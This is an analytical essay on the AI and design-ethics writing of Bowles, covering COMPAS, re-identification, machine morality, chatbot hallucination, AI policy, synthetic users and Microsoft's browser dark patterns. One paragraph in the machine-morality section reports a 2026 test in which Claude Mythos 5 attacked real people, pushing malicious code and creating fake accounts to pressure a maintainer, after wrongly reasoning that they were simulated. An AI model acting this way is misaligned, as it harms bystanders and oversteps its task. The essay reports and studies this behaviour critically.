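Bowles's requirement is most persuasive where a simpler system would work. COMPAS is proprietary, so defendants cannot inspect it, yet researchers have predicted reoffending in Broward about as accurately with transparent models that use little more than age and past offences. The requirement is less persuasive in medicine. If trials showed that an opaque system missed fewer tumours than radiologists do, delaying its use until someone could explain it would lead to avoidable deaths, and doctors already prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Explanation matters more in court, because evidence that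 a system works in general cannot show a defendant whether the court got his own case wrong.

The same essay complains that chatbots fabricate academic references because their makers put plausibility before accuracy, an argument Bowles developed in 2025.

### Records that identify people

Organisations often remove names from data before sharing the data, but Bowles warns that this protects people less than it seems to. In one of his two examples, two researchers matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix with public ratings on the film site IMDb, identified users and deduced their political leanings. A few matches can be enough to identify somebody who has rated several obscure films, because the combination is distinctive. In the other example, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that gender, date of birth and town of residence could single out more than half of the US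 population.

Sweeney's result is less surprising when you count the possibilities. Two genders, 365 birthdays and 80 years of birth make 58,400 combinations. If a town's 20,000 residents were spread evenly among them, about 71 per cent would have a combination that nobody else in the town shared. In a city of a million, almost nobody would. To identify someone from a unique combination, an investigator still has to find the same details beside a name in another source, such as an electoral roll.

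Bowles forecast that AI would do this better than skilled researchers. It might also match old CCTV footage against a database of faces to reconstruct where someone went and whom they met. The forecast is plausible for text and images, where a person once had to notice that two accounts mention the same dog and the same commute. AI can do little with a table in which hundreds of people share every recorded detail, because the table lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

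His better point is that "data that is harmless today may make you traceable tomorrow". An organisation cannot recall a published dataset when better tools arrive, so when it promises anonymity, it is predicting what other people will be able to do with the data. This favours deleting data over anonymising it, since nobody can search footage that a shop wiped after a month.

### Teaching machines right from wrong

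In *Teaching machines right from wrong*, Bowles worries that computers do exactly what people ask. A robot waiter told to serve table eight immediately might throw the food. An AI told to make its owner money might sell the house. People therefore also have to tell machines what not to do, and Bowles considers three ways to give those instructions.

The first is to write rules. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. But helping someone can require harming them, as when a surgeon cuts into a patient. A robot that had to break someone's arm to free them from a burning car would violate these laws whether it acted or not. Bowles thinks no set of rules can cover every case, which is why societies add thousands of laws to their commandments and still need judges to interpret them.

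A developer could instead give the machine one broad principle, such as producing the most happiness or helping the worst-off. Bowles objects that ethicists disagree about which principle is right, so any choice would be arbitrary. This is the weakest of his three arguments. A choice isn't arbitrary just because ethicists disagree about it, and they also disagree about the "fundamental principles" that he later wants to instil.

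Finally, the machine could learn from human behaviour, but humans cheat, lie and steal. This is a good objection to copying what people do, but a weaker one to learning from what they judge to be right, because a liar can know that lying is wrong. Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI that Bowles praises for its answers to simple moral questions, used roughly the second method. Carnegie Council's *Any progress in building moral machines with Colin Allen* describes how Delphi's makers trained it on a narrower and supposedly cleaner set of data than a general language model's, including responses that people supplied. It answered users with one of 20 or 30 verdicts, such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay".

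Bowles would prefer to raise a machine somewhat as parents raise a child. Its trainers would give it some principles, supervise it closely and let it practise on small questions, such as whether to wear pyjamas to a funeral or mow the lawn at three in the morning. They would let it make more important decisions as it improved. He doubts that companies will be so patient. He thinks commercial pressure will push AI into serious decisions first, so he expects a makeshift combination of guiding principles, human examples and a lot of trial and error. He also quotes the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who predicts that most companies will choose an AI that pursues shareholder value over one constrained by principles.

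Anthropic's approach partly resembles this combination. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and trying to give it an ideal "persona" as an assistant. Three aims are less narrow than a single principle, but they can conflict, for instance when a user asks how to make napalm. The persona is closer to virtue ethics, since it concerns the character Claude should have when handling such conflicts.

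Events in 2026 exposed a difficulty that Bowles's child-rearing comparison hides. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked real people who had no part in the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in versions where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

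A model can therefore answer moral questions correctly and still act badly. A direct question may prompt a consideration that the model overlooks while working on a task, which happens to people too. Whatever the reason, good answers about pyjamas and lawnmowers are poor evidence that a system deserves more freedom. Bowles's gradual training would have to assess conduct instead. That is also difficult, because a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may behave differently once it believes they are real.

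### Politeness to chatbots

In *Should we be polite to chatbots?*, written in early 2023 shortly before Google released its chatbot Bard, Bowles asked how people should treat machines. He first set aside harm to the chatbot, arguing that rude words can hurt only something that has feelings and understands language. He thought chatbots did neither and called them "highly sophisticated autocomplete systems", though he conceded that people may never know for certain whether a machine is sentient.

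His remaining reasons concern the effects on people. A company may have staff who correct the chatbot's answers, and they would read the abuse. Children copy their parents. After complaints that Alexa obeyed children who never said please, Amazon added a mode that thanked them when they did. Voice assistants have mostly had female voices, so habitual rudeness to them may reinforce the idea that women should be subservient.

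His main reason comes from Kant, who wrote that someone cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Bowles thinks we should also be kind to animals because they can suffer, but he thinks Kant's argument applies well to things that can't. He cites a 2013 workshop where the MIT researcher Kate Darling asked people to torture robot dinosaurs. Most refused, although they knew the toys felt nothing. Bowles would worry about anyone who lost that reluctance.

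Whether rudeness to machines makes people more callous is an empirical question. Darling's workshop showed that people dislike hurting a lifelike toy, but not that those who do it go on to treat other people worse. Many people swear at printers with no apparent harm to their character. Rudeness to a chatbot might carry over more easily because a chatbot replies in ordinary sentences, as a person would, but showing this would require evidence of how people behave afterwards.

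Bowles acknowledges that other technology ethicists see nothing wrong with being rude to AI and think people should regard it as "a mere tool, or even a slave". The best reason for their view is that courtesy may encourage people to see a product as a companion, trust it too much and forget the company behind it. Bowles shares the concern about responsibility. But people can say "please" from habit without believing anything about the listener, and being polite takes little effort. His argument is strong enough to make politeness a sensible default, but not strong enough to make it a duty.

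### Moral advice from machines

*Could machines help us be more ethical?* considers using AI as a moral adviser. People already take their dilemmas to friends and to strangers on Reddit because outsiders notice what self-interest hides. Bowles sees the appeal of a model trained on millions of texts, which might offer many outside views at once, perhaps including that of Confucius. It might also help people act on their decisions, which Bowles thinks is often harder than making them.

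He nevertheless advises readers to ignore machines' moral advice for now. He worries that people might come to depend on it and lose the ability to decide for themselves, and he notes that an AI doesn't live with the consequences of its recommendations. Ethics also requires reasons, and he thinks a language model only strings together "a plausible explanation" from human writing without understanding the duties involved. He still held this view at Elon in 2024, where he initially wanted to ban generative AI from his course because it couldn't yet do the reasoning that moral philosophy requires. After a class discussion, he let students use it to tidy nearly finished drafts.

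An early experiment found that people valued such advice. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, took 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 answer them. Members of the public, MBA students and a panel of experts rated how useful the answers were, and GPT-4 did about as well as Appiah. Appiah's columns were probably in GPT-4's training data, and advising a newspaper's readers differs from advising someone in a crisis. Bowles could also reply that people rate advice as useful when it sounds plausible, a quality he distrusts.

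But his objection confuses obeying advice with checking an argument. Someone who simply obeys an adviser needs to know that the adviser understands the problem, but someone who checks an argument can judge it on its merits, whoever or whatever produced it. A chatbot's warning that a proposed lie would hurt a sister the user had forgotten to consider is a good point even if the chatbot understands nothing. His description of models as remixing human words is also outdated now that they can solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

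His worry about dependence doesn't rest on that description, and better models may make it more serious. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) takes this risk of deskilling seriously but argues that moral advice can improve people under the right conditions, partly by inspiring them. An adviser that asks questions and sets out considerations should carry less risk than one that issues verdicts, as Delphi did.

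A deeper objection would apply however much the technology improved. *Why machines cannot be moral* draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that a dilemma belongs to a particular person, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. Advice about forgiveness from a woman who has forgiven her son's killer has an authority that the same words from a machine lack. Some advice does depend on this kind of authority, but much useful advice doesn't, including a reminder about the sister. Bowles's own, more practical conclusion is that people are responsible for what they do and can't hand that responsibility to a computer.

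### Present harms, distant risks and who decides

Bowles writes about AI's present harms and its long-term dangers together. His first essay moves from biased software to autonomous weapons, mass unemployment and machines that are cleverer than people and might not value human life. His Elon course also covered both short-term and long-term AI ethics.

Bowles connects these issues by asking who makes the decisions about AI. "Only a tiny cluster of AI firms" is making choices that he thinks deserve democratic debate. He sees regulation as part of the solution, but in 2023 he thought progress was modest, even in the European Union, because politicians wanted economic growth from AI. He therefore urged readers to ask how their schools, employers, police and armed forces use AI, and to press those in power to justify that use.

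This suits some of his questions better than others. Which errors a court should tolerate in a tool like COMPAS is a question of values, and citizens are as qualified to answer it as engineers once someone explains the trade-off. Whether companies can control a superintelligent system is partly a technical question that people can't settle by voting. But the public can decide how much risk it will accept while experts disagree, and the companies have an obvious interest in accepting more. Bowles doesn't supply a mechanism for this. A parent can question a headteacher about software in the classroom, but has no comparable access to the company that trained the model.

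He is also reluctant to say how large the long-term danger is. When colleagues at Elon asked him in 2024 whether AI was an existential threat, Bowles was surprised to find himself "prevaricating". He explained that people with more expertise tend to distrust simple answers, and that nobody likes an outsider who gives opinions and leaves before facing the consequences. These are fair reasons not to give colleagues a probability, but they are little help to a government that has to decide how much caution to demand of AI companies before anyone knows how large the danger is.

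## From 2024 to 2026: fabrication, AI policy, jobs and deception

Early in 2025 Bowles returned to his complaint that chatbots invent academic references. In his blog post *Hallucinations and fabrication*, he objects to "hallucination", the usual word for an AI system stating false information as fact. He thinks the word makes a system that is fabricating information sound like an absent-minded professor, or a stoner with unusual insight.

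### Why chatbots make things up

Bowles attributes fabrication partly to the technology. Language models work with probabilities, and as far as he knows, developers make little effort to find out which of the millions of sources they train on are reliable. A model that lacks a reference may make up something plausible. He also blames the companies' values. He says they could build systems that make their limits clear, but prefer apparent omniscience because "potential sells" in a booming market. In his view, that potential gets people talking, attracts investment and raises the share price, so companies accept fabrication as a consequence.

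Better sources alone would not solve the technical problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a well-trained model will make errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof links writing to the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. It uses a hypothetical test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and the model accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. If the model misjudges a share *m* of the statements, the share of errors in its own writing is at least 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*. *V*/*E* is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and *δ* measures a kind of inaccuracy in the model's probabilities. Both are small for facts such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

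A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a birthday from a person's name, so it has to have seen the date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

Developers could then train the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and no risk of losing one, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, for instance, guessing would raise the expected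 score only when the model was more than 75 per cent sure.

This supports Bowles's view that fabrication comes from both the technology and the companies' choices, though it suggests a more ordinary motive, which is to get high scores. Developers may also want to please customers. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), the Berkeley professor Dan Klein calls the models "plausibility engines" whose makers optimise for things like speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction. This doesn't rule out Bowles's explanation, since high scores and happy customers also impress investors.

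Developers have some control over whether a model guesses. Kalai and colleagues cite several training techniques that have reduced hallucinations, and research that used a model's internal activity to help predict whether its answers were accurate. Yet when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

This supports Bowles's claim that companies could build more candid systems, but it does little to establish their motives. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, so the company can hardly claim not to know about the problem. But a company might knowingly tolerate it for the sake of benchmark scores or customers as easily as for investors, and its models would behave the same way whatever the reason.

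One measure of guessing is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. A low rate doesn't guarantee few errors. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and answers 60 per cent of the rest wrongly makes 60 errors, while one that answers 300 correctly and only 10 per cent of the rest wrongly makes 70. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, the best possible, but would be useless.

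Declining to answer too often makes a model less useful, even when it really is unsure. Someone trying to remember the title of a novel would welcome a guess she can check, but a lawyer looking for a precedent is better off with no answer than an invented case. A model could serve both by labelling its guesses, which would also be closer to the humility Bowles wants. The labels would have to reflect how likely each guess is to be right, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that the later training that reduces hallucinations also tends to make a model's probabilities less accurate.

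Bowles's preferred word, "fabrication", is also imperfect, because people who fabricate evidence usually mean to mislead. AI systems produce falsehoods without any intent to deceive, as *New sources of inaccuracy* points out. The word is still an improvement if it reminds readers that a company chose to sell a system that does this.

### AI maximalism and its forecasts

In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government published a plan to make AI central to Britain's economy. Bowles responded with *On AI maximalism*, a post he described as rushed and speculative. He thought British and American leaders had begun to treat AI as an economic saviour and as essential to national security, and that most of this was "posturing, not considered policy".

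Bowles wrote that nobody serious in technology expected AI to double productivity in five years, "But Starmer does." This overstates Starmer's claim. The Independent's *The prime minister's mission for AI to transform Britain* (2025) reports him as suggesting that productivity might double in five or ten years. The Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak had already said that AI could double it within a decade, according to The Spectator's *Britain should embrace the AI revolution* (2024).

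Bowles was right to be sceptical even of the weaker version. Output per hour would have to grow by about 15 per cent a year to double in five years, or about 7 per cent a year to double in ten. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) puts American productivity growth in the computer boom of the late 1990s at roughly 3 per cent a year. At that rate, doubling takes more than 23 years. The article found no comparable AI boom by May 2026.

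The charge of "posturing" is less fair. Critch and Luke, in *What do we Know About Labour's AI Policy, and will it Work?*, list specific commitments, including twenty times as much public computing capacity, a National Data Library and special zones for AI infrastructure. They doubt the plan will work, partly because Britain lacks the necessary energy supply, but it could fail and still have been a considered policy.

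Bowles expected precaution to fall out of fashion. He predicted that bad companies would dismiss ethics as "woke obstruction", the harms would happen anyway, and the same companies would then need ethicists for "post-facto damage mop-up". British policy partly fits this prediction. In *Yes, AI can make our lives better*, Mason describes a government that has avoided a broad AI law like the European Union's and acts on particular abuses, such as apps that make fake nude images. Google's removal of its weapons pledge weeks after the post also fits.

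Precaution kept some political support in the United States. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. That September California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Bowles had allowed for something like this when he wrote that much would depend on the gap between enthusiastic politicians and a fearful public.

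He also predicted that machine-learning engineers would become more valuable but that user-experience (UX) designers and researchers would not. The evidence on designers is thin. Conference notes from UXLx (2026) report that fewer than half of the participants in a study of design careers planned to stay on their current path for the next five years. This suggests an unsettled profession, but people change paths for many reasons.

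Bowles believed that the threat to jobs in general was "real and looming" and that no government was ready for it. Research from 2025 is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment of more experienced workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours worked in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark.

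The American result is consistent with employers keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners, though other economic changes could explain part of it. That would be serious for graduates looking for work, but it is a much smaller change than the wave of job losses Bowles feared. Both studies predate the AI systems of 2026, so they cannot show whether that wave is coming, and his claim about governments can be tested only if it comes.

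In his boldest forecast, Bowles expected mass protests unless AI soon made people's lives outside work much better. He thought these protests could bring alternative parties to power, probably on the far right. The forecast is hard to test because such a party could win for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as immigration or the cost of living. Bowles also gave no date, so events can make the forecast look less likely but can't refute it.

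### Automated design and synthetic users

Bowles was already pessimistic about designers in July 2024, when he told the podcast *Content + AI* that AI would soon allow almost fully automated product development. He expected "rapidly iterating mediocrity rather than considered excellence", according to Larry Swanson's notes.

This could happen if software generates a hundred versions of a page, shows each to some of the users and keeps whichever gets the most purchases. This process can find improvements that no designer would have thought of, but only in what the company measures. Trust is hard to measure, as the notes mention, so a version that sells slightly more but makes customers slightly more suspicious would probably win. DIGIT Lab's *Hybrid creativity in 2026* (2026) similarly warns that designs will become more alike if designers use AI as a shortcut, though its headline claim that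 human creativity will "flatline by 2027" is a forecast and rather hard to take literally.

Some designers are more hopeful. *Don't "Trust the Process"* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk by Jenny Wen, a design lead at Anthropic, who argues that the usual practice of producing research, personas and plans before building anything may be outdated. Designers can now make prototypes quickly, and she thinks their value lies in choosing well among them. Faster prototyping would help Bowles too, because a team could make a provocatype in an afternoon, but someone would still have to allow time for the argument it is meant to start.

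He also dislikes calling AI magical, because "the problem with magic is it's intentionally deceptive". People at a magic show know the magician is tricking them and have paid for it, but someone who buys a "magical" assistant may not know which of its abilities are real.

In *Picking Up The Pieces*, a talk he gave at a conference in Brighton in early 2025, Bowles attacked "synthetic users that eliminate the need to talk to real people". A synthetic user is a language model that answers a researcher's questions as if it were, say, a retired nurse with poor eyesight. *Anchoring insights*, an account of the conference by its organiser, Clearleft, reports his argument that companies will use AI where it is cheaper, even if it is no better than people, and that many jobs will disappear before new ones emerge.

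Synthetic users are fast and cheap, and they can be surprisingly accurate. In *Fish Food 652*, onlydeadfish recommends them for exploring ideas and cites a Stanford study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), that imitated more than 1,000 people. Park and colleagues interviewed each person for about two hours and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted the participants' answers to a large social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

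This is impressive, but the researchers had to interview 1,000 real people first. The result suggests that a company could get more out of its interviews, but it is much weaker support for inventing a nurse from a one-line description. Predicting answers to standard survey questions is also easier than discovering what nobody thought to ask. For example, a team at Airbnb might never have asked a synthetic neighbour about the noise of suitcases on cobbles at four in the morning.

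Fine (2026), a UX researcher, calls AI-generated personas "fiction dressed as research" and would use AI to analyse data from real users instead. The design researchers at Stby (2026) suggest a compromise in which researchers use synthetic users to work out which questions are worth asking real people, and the synthetic users flag any question they lack the data to answer. If models could flag these questions reliably, that would also deal with the fabrication problem.

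Bowles himself recommends some imaginary people, including the persona non grata and any character the designated dissenter plays. Teams use these characters to raise questions, and nobody treats their answers as findings. Using synthetic users in the same way could be respectable. The danger is that a manager who sees fifty fluent interviews with them will think the research is finished.

### Microsoft's browser tactics

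Bowles thinks it is sometimes acceptable to influence people. In *If you think all design is manipulation, please stop designing* (2022), he wrote that design influences and persuades, but "if it manipulates, something's wrong." In *Thoughts on harmful design*, a statement to British regulators from around late 2023, he blamed deceptive patterns mainly on growth teams and managers who chase metrics. He also predicted that AI would make such patterns harder to fight.

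His most detailed work on the subject concerns Microsoft. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, commissioned him and Harry Brignull, the researcher who coined the term "dark patterns", to examine how Microsoft treats Windows users who prefer other browsers to its own, Edge. Mozilla announced their first report in *Over the Edge* in January 2024. Bowles and Brignull found that Microsoft repeatedly used harmful design patterns to push people towards Edge. When someone used Edge to download Google's Chrome, for example, Edge inserted an advertisement for itself at the top of Google's page.

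In *Over the Edge 2.0*, Brignull and Bowles (2026) repeated the work with eight simulated computers. They ran Windows 10 and Windows 11 with the region set to the United States, India, the United Kingdom or Germany, recorded what appeared on screen and compared it with a list of 16 harmful patterns. The advertisement on Google's page still appeared in every region except Germany. They also made Vivaldi, a small rival browser, the default on Windows 10, backed up the computer and restored the backup to a new Windows 11 machine, where Edge was now the default. Vivaldi appeared in a search with an "Open" button, but the button led to Microsoft's app store, where they had to install it again.

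The new report also covers Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. When Copilot includes a link in an answer, the link opens in Copilot's own side panel instead of the user's chosen browser. Brignull and Bowles consider two defences, that a side panel is more convenient and that Copilot may give better help if it can read the page. They reject the first as far too weak to justify overriding an explicit instruction. They call doing so paternalism, which most ethicists accept only for strong reasons, as in making motorcyclists wear helmets. They take the second more seriously but reply that Copilot could explain the benefit and ask permission. This seems right, since asking would preserve nearly all of the benefit.

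Copilot also asks to use the person's Edge data. In the same version, both data settings were on by default in the United States and India, and off in Britain and Germany. Several other patterns were missing in Germany, where the European Union's Digital Markets Act restricts large platforms. Brignull and Bowles conclude that regulation works, at least partly, and that Microsoft would have dropped the patterns everywhere if it were committed to fairness. They had argued in 2024 that a decision made solely to avoid punishment "is not an ethical decision", though users in Germany still benefit from it.

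The evidence has limits. Mozilla competes with Microsoft, as the report acknowledges, though anyone can check the public screenshots. The report also relies on two experts' judgements of the screens and did not test how ordinary users responded. Experiments elsewhere suggest such designs can have large effects. Chile's consumer agency found that changing the default in a cookie banner cut the share of people rejecting cookies from 67.2 to 5.5 per cent.

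Brignull and Bowles suspect that harmful patterns helped Edge gain users, but their own figures give this little support. Some of the patterns are missing in Germany, yet between early 2024 and early 2026 Edge's share of browsing on Windows rose by 6.6 percentage points there, compared with 4.3 in the United States and 4.2 in India. If the missing patterns were driving growth, one would expect Edge to have grown less in Germany. The comparison doesn't show that the patterns are harmless, since marketing and much else differ between countries and some patterns remain in Germany, but it is a reason for caution about their effect on the market.

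Brignull and Bowles's moral argument doesn't depend on that effect. They say every pattern on their list involves deception, coercion or manipulation, which people can object to even when nobody can demonstrate harm. A design deceives users if it gives them a false understanding, and coerces them if it leaves them worse off by blocking a reasonable option. It manipulates them if it bypasses their reasoning or wears them down with extra clicks. The last definition needs a limit, because some extra steps protect people, including the handwritten "I agree" that Bowles once proposed.

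### Deception without a deceiver

By the time the second report appeared, Bowles had left digital design. In his November 2025 talk *Exit Interview*, he attributed this to disillusionment rather than burnout. He thought the craft now served "the false gods of metrics and efficiency" and that the industry was eagerly adopting methods that would turn its own work into a commodity. Earlier that year, his main project was a collection of short essays for practitioners on questions such as whether ethics is subjective and whether responsible technology is futile under capitalism. By March 2026, his website had announced that he was doing a PhD on deception in automated design.

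In a talk for the School of Critical Design, he had already raised the question "should robots ever lie to us?" Philosophers disagree about what would count as a lie. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We Need to Talk About Deception*, describe a dispute between those who think social robots often involve deception and those who doubt it. A robot might tell a woman with dementia that her dead husband will be home later, which is a false statement about the world, though perhaps a kind one. It might pretend to be sad, which may fool nobody. It might also hide the fact that it is filming her, which betrays her trust for somebody else's benefit.

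According to the published summary of his *Exit Interview* talk, Bowles thinks some deception is acceptable, such as placebo buttons, which do nothing except make people feel in control. This is in some tension with the claim that people can object to deception even when it does no harm. He could reconcile the two by asking whether users would mind if they found out, which is close to his front-page test. Most people would forgive a placebo button at a pedestrian crossing more readily than a secret camera.

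Deception is harder to identify when design is automated. Suppose a company tells an AI system to reduce cancellations, and the system tries thousands of layouts and keeps one in which customers mistake "pause" for "cancel". No designer decided to mislead anyone, and the system may have no intentions. If deception requires intent, nobody has deceived the customers. Brignull and Bowles avoid this result by counting unintentional misinformation as deception, though their definition would also cover an honest mistake in a train timetable. The company is easier to hold responsible, because it can foresee that software rewarded only for keeping customers will sometimes find ways to trap them.
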